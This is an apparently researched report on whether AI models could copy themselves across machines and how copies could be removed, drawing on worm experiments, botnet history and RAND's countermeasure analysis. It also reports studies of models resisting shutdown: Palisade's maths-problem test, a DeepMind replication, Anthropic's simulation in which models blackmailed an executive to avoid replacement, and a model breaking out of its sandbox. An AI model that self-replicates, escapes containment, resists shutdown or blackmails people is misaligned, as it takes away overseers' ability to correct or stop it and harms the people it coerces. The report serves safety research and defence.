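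A University of Toronto team tried a different way of getting computing power. The team built a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without human help, around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Most computers on a typical network can't run even a model of that size. According to CleverHans, the team's research blog, when the worm took over a weak machine, such as a household device, that machine sent its questions to a copy of the model on a more powerful machine that the worm had also taken over. The victims' machines thus supplied the computing power for the fifth stage, so the worm didn't depend on paid computing.

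Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a full attack by what appears to be this worm at about 37%. A worm that fails against one target can try another, so unreliable agents can still make a fairly reliable worm. If five attempts were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.63^5, or about 90%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because an owner who has repaired one machine on a network has usually repaired the others.

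The household devices that the worm hijacks can't run the model themselves, so they lose access to it if they lose contact with the powerful machines that can. Defenders could therefore concentrate on those few machines.

### Fifteen TV boxes and eight simulated devices

Anthropic's researchers asked whether a self-replicating model needs powerful machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports several experiments that news coverage sometimes conflated.

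In the simplest experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and split Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone, which takes up 13 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed a 300-word email takes about 17 minutes. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly capable model can run on very cheap devices, but doesn't show whether it could have copied itself onto them without help.

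A second experiment tested installation. Devices differ in their processors, operating systems and available software, so a fixed program often fails on one that its author didn't anticipate. The researchers asked Qwen 3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters, to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The model it installed was again a different one, Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters.

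Agents succeeded more often when they had notes from earlier attempts. After each failure, the researchers started a new agent and gave it its predecessors' notes. 量子位 reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations between 61% and 84%, although the model's weights never changed. Access to a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help, because the small model couldn't come up with the right questions. Cloos and colleagues found a similar benefit from written memory in their island experiment. If a worm passed on notes in this way, later copies could handle unfamiliar devices better than the first one did.

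The third experiment tested whether a worm could spread. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, closed the network off from the internet and put a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to each one and start a working model there. Among the open-weight models that directed the worm, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. Under its direction, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

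Zhou and Freeman estimated, from how fast small models have improved, that a small model would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and that small replicators carrying their own weights might be possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with its numbers doubling over days, and to be hard to shut down because there would be no central place to do so. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

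### Which model was copying which?

In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, answered the headline with "Yeah, no." Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines didn't require a password. He thought Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed, and that the results still hadn't shown what the headline suggested.

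Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. They call the spreading test an upper bound because of the missing passwords, and Saxton (2026) points out in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The missing passwords are also less artificial than they sound. Criminals have built networks of more than two million hijacked devices, many of them cheap TV boxes, without help from a language model. Kurtzer's point about instructions is correct, but it concerns whether an agent would choose to spread, and a person who wanted a worm could give an agent the same instructions.

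The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also includes an objection that matters more for containment, which is that the controlling model ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 made the decisions from outside the eight devices, and each device received a copy of the much weaker Llama 3.1. Whoever ran GLM-5.2 could have stopped the spread by switching it off. The devices would have kept their copies of Llama, but nothing in the test suggests that Llama could have carried on by itself. The worm therefore had a single point at which it could be stopped, unlike the replicators described in the headline.

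This objection doesn't apply to Palisade's chain of Qwen copies, because each machine ran the model that was doing the work. But Qwen 3.6 needed machines with suitable processors, which are less common than TV boxes and more likely to have an owner who watches the bill. Experiments have shown one model directing its own spread across powerful machines and another running on cheap ones, but nobody has yet demonstrated a model that directs its own spread across cheap machines.

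Saxton tested a Google model with one billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could use. It followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then it tried to turn on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. One evening with one model proves little, but a worm on a single TV box would have to use a model not much larger than this, because even the 9-billion-parameter Qwen takes up 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, which is more memory than one box has.

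### Why downloadable models limit what a boundary can do

Suppose a laboratory trains the first model that can spread by itself across ordinary machines, and contains it perfectly. Some months later, another company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, and anyone can now run it without the laboratory's monitoring or safeguards. Although the first model never escaped, containing it protected the public from this ability only until a comparable model could be downloaded.

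How long that takes depends partly on how far ahead the laboratory was, so the protection should last longer for a model stronger than anything on public sale.

GLM-5.2, the model that completed Anthropic's test, was new in June. That month, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that criminals could now download a capable model and run it themselves, instead of buying stolen access to commercial models or prompts that get around the safeguards. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said his company will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year.

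A model that anyone can download may still be hard to run. A replicator built on one of the largest open-weight models would need machines that are scarce and closely watched, so an ability has to reach small models before it can spread to cheap devices. Anthropic's forecast implies that this takes roughly another six months, from GLM-5.2 in June to a small model at the end of the year. For household devices, the total delay is those six months plus the time the first downloadable model took to catch up with the laboratory.

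Such a delay has some value because it gives owners time to secure their machines. The agents in Palisade's and Anthropic's tests got into other machines through missing passwords or through flaws that a competent administrator would have repaired. The skill of the people using the models may also lag behind that of the models. Researchers told Axios that much of the AI-written malware they had seen in real attacks wasn't very good.

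Open weights also change METR's first stage. In 2024 the obvious route began with a model getting out of a guarded data centre, so RepliBench tested whether models could get weights past security. A replicator based on an open-weight model doesn't have to do this. Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm could download its weights again from a public site instead of carrying them. The site's operator could then block the worm, but only if they could tell its requests from everyone else's, and only until the worm found another site with the same file.

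The structural argument's third premise, that no single party can stop everything, is therefore most plausible when an agent runs on its own copy of an open-weight model. The model's developer may have had no part in releasing the agent onto the internet.

### From prepared machines to the open internet

The table sets the tests beside what has happened outside them.

| Stage | In tests | Outside tests |
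|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | RepliBench's models got weights past simple security | Anyone can download open weights; no public report describes a model taking its own from a developer |
| Obtain computing power | Agents took over machines with deliberate weaknesses | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but their models stayed on OpenAI's machines |
| Start a copy | Qwen 3.6 left working copies in three further countries | No known case without a person's help |
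| Stay running | Copies worked when the researchers checked them; long survival remains untested | No known case for a model with its own weights |
| Pay or take | The Toronto worm used its victims' processors | Spore.fun's agents earned money with their developers' help, and all the offspring failed |

The fourth row has the least evidence. The tests ended once a copy worked, but a replicator on the internet would have to survive weeks of restarts, software updates and people disconnecting machines. The models tested in RepliBench had difficulty with this stage in 2025, and the later experiments provide more evidence about getting onto a machine than about staying there.

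The TV box experiment shows how hard it could be to keep a model running across many small devices. Each of the fifteen boxes held a different part of the model, so the group needed all of them. A very large network might keep running after losing any single box, as 量子位 suggests, but this one couldn't. If each box were switched on and reachable 95% of the time, all fifteen would be available together only 46% of the time (0.95^15). Keeping spare copies of each part would solve this, but would require more boxes. The fifteen were also on one local network. Few households own that many TV boxes, so a real group would have to pass its work between homes for every token, and would probably be slower still.

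A worm would also encounter devices its designers hadn't planned for. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's judgement that the experiment revealed "significant challenges". Unlike older worms, an AI worm can work out how to use an unfamiliar device, but it is also much larger. Older worms were often small enough to arrive unnoticed, while copying a model of a few billion parameters involves sending gigabytes of data to a device that normally receives video. That traffic could help network operators notice the copies and remove them.

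METR's doubts about scale have held up better than its account of how replication would start. Zhou and Freeman considered what would happen if a worm took over all two million devices in Kimwolf, one of the largest criminal networks. In groups of fifteen, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. According to an estimate reported by 量子位, together the copies would match the output of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip. Forty chips would add little to a laboratory's computing power, so the copies could not compete with a laboratory in research or in training better models.

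Crime needs much less computing power than research does. At the speed measured on the TV boxes, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly nine million short emails a day. A replicator could therefore be a lasting and costly nuisance at a far smaller scale than it would need to rival its makers.

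## Can copies be removed once they are spread across many machines?

How long a replicator remains a nuisance depends on whether it copies itself faster than its copies are removed, as the fourth premise of the structural argument assumes. That premise compares average rates, which can mislead when there are few copies, because bad luck can wipe out a small population that would otherwise have grown.

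### Agents that start other agents

In Takashita's model of agents that need permission to multiply, an agent makes *b* requests, each approved with probability *p*, and its line is certain to die out unless *bp* is more than 1. Above that threshold, the line may still die out by chance. Henry Watson and Francis Galton studied the same kind of process in the 1870s to explain why families die out.

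Suppose that *b* = 8 and *p* = 0.1375, so that *bp* = 1.1, and let *q* be the probability that one agent's line dies out. A request can lead nowhere in two ways. The operator may refuse it, with probability 1 − *p*, or may approve it and the new agent's own line may die out, with probability *pq*. The whole line dies out only if all eight requests lead nowhere:

*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)^8

Setting *q* = 1 always solves this equation, but when *bp* is more than 1, the correct solution is a smaller one. Here it is about 0.80, so the line survives about 20% of the time. In Takashita's simulation, 20.9% of lines reached 100,000 agents. When he lowered the approval rate to 11.25%, which makes *bp* 0.9, none did.

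The operator in the first case refuses more than 86% of requests, yet one line of copies in five keeps growing. Takashita concludes that the outcome depends on the overall approval rate rather than any single decision. An operator who approves only the requests that look reasonable may not know whether the system is above or below the threshold.

Above the threshold, he recommends capping the total number of times agents can start. In simulations where each agent had two successors on average, a cap of 4,096 always kept the population below 100,000. That result is true almost by definition, but a cap has the advantage of working at any approval rate. However, somebody must be able to count every start, which is feasible inside one company's system but not across the internet.

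### A race between copying and deletion

A replicator on other people's machines doesn't ask for approval, so a different model suits it better. In a birth and death model, each copy produces new ones at rate *L* and defenders delete it at rate *M*. (These are the *r* and *d* of the fourth premise.) The next thing to happen to a copy is deletion, with probability *M*/(*L* + *M*), or the creation of a second copy, with probability *L*/(*L* + *M*). In the second case, both copies' lines have to die out. The probability *q* that a single copy's line dies out is therefore given by

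*q* = *M*/(*L* + *M*) + [*L*/(*L* + *M*)]*q*²

The solutions are 1 and *M*/*L*. If defenders delete at least as fast as the replicator copies, extinction is certain. If *M* is below *L*, one copy's line dies out with probability *M*/*L*. With *n* copies, all *n* lines have to die out, which happens with probability (*M*/*L*)^*n*.

The table gives the probability of extinction for some invented values.

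| Copies at the start | *M*/*L* = 0.99 | *M*/*L* = 0.9 | *M*/*L* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

In the first column, defenders delete 99 copies for every 100 that appear. At that rate, a single copy will almost certainly die out, but 1,000 copies almost certainly won't.

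Zhou and Freeman expect the numbers of a small replicator to double over days. Suppose they double every three days when nobody interferes. Then *L* is (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 a day, and the population shrinks only if the average copy lasts less than 3/ln 2 days, or about 4.3. Just below this limit, the population shrinks slowly: if the average copy lasts four days, 100,000 copies take about 20 months to fall to one, compared with about six weeks if it lasts two days.

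Removal also gets harder the later it starts. OpenAI's agents posted on a German wiki for six weeks. In that time, a replicator that doubled every three days would double 14 times, growing from one copy to about 16,000.

Both models assume that each copy survives or fails independently and that there are always more machines to take over. Real worms run out of vulnerable machines. If all the copies share a flaw, a defender may be able to delete them together, in which case having 1,000 copies offers little protection.

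### Closing the way in

Defenders can improve the ratio by deleting copies faster, which raises *M*, or by repairing the flaws that let copies in, which lowers *L*. They had a chance to do both with the Morris worm, the best-known early worm. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes how it began breaking into computers on the evening of 2 November 1988. The worm eventually spread to thousands of machines and disrupted connections for many days.

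Programmers at Purdue and Berkeley found ways to stop the Morris worm and repaired the flaws it used in about a day. Distributing the repairs was harder because some organisations, including the US Department of Defense, had disconnected from the internet to avoid infection. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, recalls that disconnecting also "broke down our major communications channel" and delayed the recovery. Officials who reviewed the episode on 8 November wanted another way to reach people. Castro's *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation* lists an emergency broadcast network and a coordination centre on call around the clock.

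In 1988, most computers on the internet belonged to universities, government agencies and a few companies, which presumably had staff who could install a patch. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected ordinary people's computers. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of machines still didn't have the patch by January 2009. Conficker also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs.

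*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the clean-up of infected machines in 62 countries. Researchers had taken over the web addresses from which the machines fetched instructions, so they could detect each machine when it connected. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year after its peak. Nearly a million remained after six years.

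Several countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers remove the infections. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the centres made a difference to the spread or removal of the Conficker worm. Two North American providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than use of the Windows versions it could infect, which suggests that people with infected computers were slower than most to replace them.

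A decline of 37% a year means that an infection lasted about two years on average, or roughly 180 times the 4.3 days in the illustration. The comparison is a little unfair because Conficker was mostly harmless by then, so few people hurried to remove it, and because any reinfections offset some of the removals. Still, it is a good indication of what to expect when removal depends on action by millions of separate owners.

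Automatic updates don't have this problem. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software, whose users often turn off automatic updates, had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with little, after adjusting for their level of computer development. Asghari and colleagues count automatic updates and unattended clean-up among the strongest tools.

### Taking over the controls

The Conficker worm did less damage than its size suggests because defenders concentrated on cutting it off from the people directing it. Its infected machines formed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. Each day the machines tried to contact 250 new web addresses, and its operators needed to register only one to reach them. A group that included Microsoft, academics and the companies that run internet domains registered or blocked the addresses first.

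The group made two mistakes in March 2009 that let the authors update some of the machines to a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day, which made the group's work harder. Some of these machines were later used to sell fake antivirus software to almost a million people. But the authors lost control of most of the botnet. SecurityWeek reports that a review of the group's work called this its greatest achievement and the failure to clean the infected machines its greatest failure, while admitting that a full clean-up may never have been realistic.

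The police went further with Emotet, a botnet that spread through email attachments and whose operators sold access to its victims' computers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took over Emotet's several hundred servers in January 2021 and redirected the infected machines to their own servers. According to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021), German police then sent the machines a module that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April, without the computers' owners having to do anything. In the model's terms, the police raised *M* for all the copies at once.

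Emotet returned in November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020 (Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, 2021). The new Emotet was small at first. The police had arrested two people and deleted nearly every copy, but somebody still had the program and a partner willing to spread it. Someone could spread a replicator built on an open-weight model again in the same way, even after all its copies had been deleted.

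Seizing servers has also left many devices infected in more recent cases. Police disrupted the SystemBC botnet in 2024, but it later controlled more than 10,000 internet addresses, according to SC Media's *More than 10,000 IPs hijacked by SystemBC botnet*. In December 2024, Germany seized the control servers of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet that includes devices that were already compromised when people bought them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that the Shadowserver organisation has since redirected the traffic of nearly three million of these devices.

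An AI replicator might not have a central point of control that defenders can seize. If the model making the decisions runs in one place, as GLM-5.2 did in Anthropic's test, switching it off leaves the other machines without direction, much like the machines infected with Conficker. But if every copy includes a model that can make its own decisions, defenders have to delete each copy.

### A botnet that nobody runs

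Mozi is a network of this kind that doesn't use AI. It infects routers, video recorders and other cheap devices, which pass the program directly to each other. In late 2023, somebody sent the network an update that shut down the infection and took its place. It is unclear who did it, but news reports at the time described a complete takedown.

For *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen spent ten months in 2025 monitoring what was left after the takedown. They found about 12,500 infected machines on an average day, close to what earlier studies had counted before the takedown. They saw no new versions of the program. The newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022, and the address where infected machines reported to their former operators seemed to be offline.

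Half of individual infections ended within about ten and a half hours, and the average lasted two days. For the total to stay steady at that rate, Mozi would have to infect roughly 6,000 machines a day. On these figures, removal was fast enough to beat the 4.3-day deadline in the illustration, but it didn't reduce the total because the flaws remained and Mozi copied itself just as fast. In Pakistan, infections rose from September 2025, possibly because people had connected more old, vulnerable devices.

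Even this network depended on some machines more than others. Each device keeps a list of others to contact, and 83 machines that stayed online the whole time these lists were being scraped appeared on the lists of 71% of the rest. Mohammed and colleagues think that removing such long-lived machines, or filling the lists with false entries, could break up the network. The study doesn't report anyone trying this on Mozi since the takedown.

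Mozi persists by repeating the same old attacks. A replicator that could find new ways into machines would be harder to remove, though it would also be much larger.

### Electromagnetic pulses, shutdowns and hunters

If ordinary clean-up failed, a government might consider drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, examines three such measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. Vermeer chose them because they could have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone.

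The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear warheads exploded in space, which would cause voltage surges in electronics on the ground. The strongest effects cover a fairly small area, so reaching the whole of the mainland United States would take about 50 to 100 explosions, and reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field to a tenth, and the data centres that would be the main targets may well be similarly protected. The damage to electricity grids could be enormous, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

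Shutting down the internet would hurt people less directly, but the harm would still be massive, since banks, emergency services and power companies all use it. He looks at three ways of doing it:

- *Routing.* The largest network companies could stop telling one another how to reach their parts of the internet. This would make most of it unreachable, but the US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at the same time, and many are abroad.
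- *Names.* Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all of them shut down, most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI could go on using the numerical addresses.
- *Cables and exchanges.* Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links, so some traffic would always find a way round.

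Vermeer considers the first two perhaps feasible, at least for a while, and a complete physical shutdown impossible on any useful timescale. None of the three would delete any copies. People would still have to find the copies without using the internet, a difficulty that responders to the Morris worm faced in a milder form.

His third option is to use other programs to attack the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while its target would have to scavenge for hardware. But the restrictions needed to keep a hunter under human control may stop it from winning, and without them it could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are still highly speculative.

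Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and put great weight on prevention. His analysis is preliminary and deals with an extreme case. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a data centre, which he notes would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. His pessimism about stopping a worldwide catastrophe therefore doesn't apply to a few hundred copies on machines that somebody can find.

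### What makes an AI replicator easier to remove

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that defenders would have to find every piece of an AI that had copied itself around the world. With billions of devices to search, they might never be sure they had finished. This is true, but the Conficker worm suggests that defenders can prevent most of the harm without finding every copy. Defenders also have some advantages against a language model that they didn't have against Conficker.

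The most obvious way to detect a replicator is by its size, since moving gigabytes of weights ought to attract attention. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without anyone noticing in time, and that many networks have far weaker monitoring. But those thieves had to go unnoticed only once or a few times, while a replicator has to move its weights to every new machine. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each transfer, they would have a 92% chance of noticing at least one in the first 50 (1 − 0.95^50). One detection is enough to start an investigation, after which defenders know what to look for.

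A model's size doesn't slow copying much. A connection that takes nine days to upload a terabyte can upload the 13 gigabytes of a compressed Gemma 4 in about three hours. The scarcity of machines that can run a large model is a bigger obstacle. Splitting the model among many weak machines avoids this obstacle, but Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that delays and limited bandwidth would then slow the model down and could make it easier to detect. They expect engineers to overcome these problems within a few years.

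Copies of one program also share its weaknesses. A patch that blocks one copy blocks the rest, and an instruction that shuts down one may shut down all of them, as the uninstall module did with Emotet. Malware authors try to avoid this by making each copy look different. Emotet changed its own code every time it ran, according to Eurojust. A model could rewrite the program around it more thoroughly than that, but gigabytes of weights would be harder to disguise. A search for the weights would also turn up people who had downloaded the model legitimately, though weights on a router or a TV box would rarely have an innocent explanation.

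A replicator that takes days to double gives defenders more time than most worms do. If it doubled every three days, it would take a month to grow from one copy to 1,000 and two months to reach a million. In 1988, programmers had repairs ready in about a day. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the replicator early, and slow growth is easier to miss.

With these advantages, defenders could probably remove copies of a large model that needs data-centre hardware faster than it spreads. Few machines can run it, and a hosting company can switch off a server as soon as it learns what is running there, so an average removal time of under four days seems achievable. The danger is that a server's owner may not know a copy is running on it. A small replicator on household devices would be much harder to remove, because it would have millions of possible hosts whose owners may take years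 to act, if Conficker is any guide. Defenders could still succeed if manufacturers repaired the devices automatically or internet providers blocked the copies' traffic, since neither measure requires the owner to act.

However, many cheap devices never receive updates, and nobody has the authority to order every provider to act. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would grow about a thousandfold in each month that providers spent deciding what to do, until the replicator began to run out of machines.

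## Would an agent try to keep itself running?

Copies of an agent are harder to remove if they resist. The structural argument's fifth premise is that agents have reasons to keep running, or that the ones that keep running are the ones that remain. Researchers have examined the first possibility with calculations, proofs and experiments on commercial models. The second comes from evolutionary theory and doesn't require any agent to care whether it survives.

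### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so preventing this serves its goal even if it doesn't fear death or value its existence. Omohundro expected such a robot to copy itself onto other machines and take resources for the same reason, unless its designers were very careful. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while very smart people continued to dispute it.

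In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that self-preservation is one of several subgoals that help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that survival helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. An agent may have several goals, and if it also cares about what people want, it may have more reason to stop than to carry on.

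### What ten more steps are worth

Suppose an agent's task needs ten more steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance that somebody stops the agent for good. The agent finishes with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If it values a finished task at 1 and cares about nothing else, carrying on as normal is worth about 0.60 to it. Removing the risk would raise this to 1, so the agent would give up as much as about 40% of the task's value to remove it.

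The incentive shrinks as the agent nears the end of the task. With five steps left, it would give up at most 23% of the task's value. With one step left, it would give up 5%, and after the last step it would give up nothing.

Several changes to the example weaken or remove the incentive. If the task becomes worthless after a deadline, the agent has no reason to run past it, though it still has a reason to avoid being stopped earlier. A second goal can also outweigh the incentive. If the agent values obeying its operators more than 40% as much as completing the task, it leaves the off switch alone.

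An agent also has less reason to avoid shutdown if another agent will finish the job. If a successor would complete the task 95% of the time, the original agent can expect 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.98, and would give up only 2% to avoid a shutdown. But it now has a reason to make sure that the successor exists and has its notes. This helps an operator who wants to switch off one machine, but it may not help one who wants the activity to end.

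The most direct change is to make the agent indifferent to shutdown, for example by scoring a stopped task the same as a finished one. This works only if the agent values both outcomes exactly equally. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence its own off button. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent reliably prevents anyone from pressing the button if it expects to do better running, and presses the button itself if it expects to do better switched off.

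Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, but tries to do as well as possible within whatever time it gets. Such an agent would give up nothing to remove the risk in the example. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in simple grid games, and the agents came close to the ideal. Thorstad objects that if pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, these agents press it only about half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers. An employer might not want an agent that has no preference between working all day and stopping at noon.

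### The assumptions behind Turner's theorem

Omohundro's argument concerns one goal at a time. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to establish what holds for most goals. They modeled the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a score. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

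To see how the proof works, suppose the agent could remain forever in any of four states: "off", A, B and C. If a reward function scores "off" highest, swapping the scores of "off" and A produces one that scores A highest, and similar swaps do the same for B and C. So if all the scores differ, "off" scores highest in only a quarter of their possible rearrangements. With 99 alternatives to "off", it scores highest in 1%.

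Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore the best strategy under most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's real scoring.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of a finite world and acts optimally in it. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care about its average reward over an unlimited future, or to discount the future very little. "Most" refers to rearrangements of scores and doesn't measure how often developers would produce such a goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard.

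In his thesis, Turner (2022) extended the results to many decision-making procedures that are not optimal. He has also argued that trained systems do not generally aim at the reward used to train them. For this reason, *The Veto Variable* (2026) warns against applying the theorems directly to trained models, and it treats it as an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable.

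Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to close this gap. Many goals are consistent with everything an agent did in training but would lead it to behave differently in new situations. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these goals, it will probably avoid shutdown in a suitable new situation, because doing so serves most of them. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one.

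Language models carry lessons over to new situations, including bad lessons. A model that Anthropic trained on tasks that rewarded cheating later broke out of its sandbox in simulations. The theorems show that many possible goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but only experiments can show whether a given model acts on that reason.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In the best-known experiment, run in 2025, Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which they requested one at a time. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

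Palisade then told the models in advance to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times.

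| What the model was told | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down, in a notice that came only after the answers were in | 100% |

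The 7% looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. Many failures were attempts to submit the answers early or save them. Sometimes Gemini issued no command at all, apparently because it thought that was how to comply. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, the model considered in its reasoning whether the notice was part of the puzzle.

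The bottom two rows of the table best show whether a model values survival for its own sake. Such a model should resist hardest when it faces deletion, and should still resist after finishing its work. Gemini did neither, nor did o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs each. This pattern matches the worked example, in which the agent has no reason to avoid being stopped once it has finished the last step.

Palisade doesn't dispute this. It says it never claimed the models had a general wish to survive, and that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete the task. The remaining disagreement is about how much that matters. In the comments under the post, one critic argued that the models had followed the reasoning Omohundro described but gave more weight to clear instructions. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and the critic expected longer training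 on long tasks to strengthen the reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a model that protects a task it has been given is different from one that protects itself whenever it can, and that the experiment gives little evidence of the second kind.

The critic has the stronger argument about what to expect from more capable agents, since the logic applies to any unfinished task. But the researcher is right about the evidence, and this matters for containment because a model resisting shutdown only until it has handed in its answers is no reason to expect resistance on other people's machines a year later.

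### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, also from 2025, put sixteen models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, an essay about the study, describes its best-known scenario. The model had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 did so in 80% of runs, and Meta's Llama 4 in 12%.

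The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned survival directly. One wrote, "Self-preservation is critical." Another was told that its replacement would have the same values and priorities, but it objected that it couldn't verify this. Being replaced by a successor with the same values should remove most of an agent's reason to resist, but only if the agent believes the claim.

This looks more like a will to survive than anything in the maths test, but the scenario is also much more like a story. The essay proposes that the models were completing a familiar plot, because their training data contains a century of fiction in which machines fight back against people trying to switch them off, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* to the computer HAL 9000. A model might also have produced what it thought the researchers expected. The essay contrasts this with Anthropic's gentle "retirement interviews"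 with an older model, Claude Opus 3, which said it was at peace with its retirement and asked for somewhere to publish its reflections.

The model's written reasoning can't show whether it wanted to keep running, because a model imitating a frightened machine would write the same sentences as a frightened machine. Anthropic's researchers were unsure whether the behavior came from a drive to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion that the scenario was a test. A real executive in the same position as the fictional one would face much the same harm under any of these explanations.

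### Newer results

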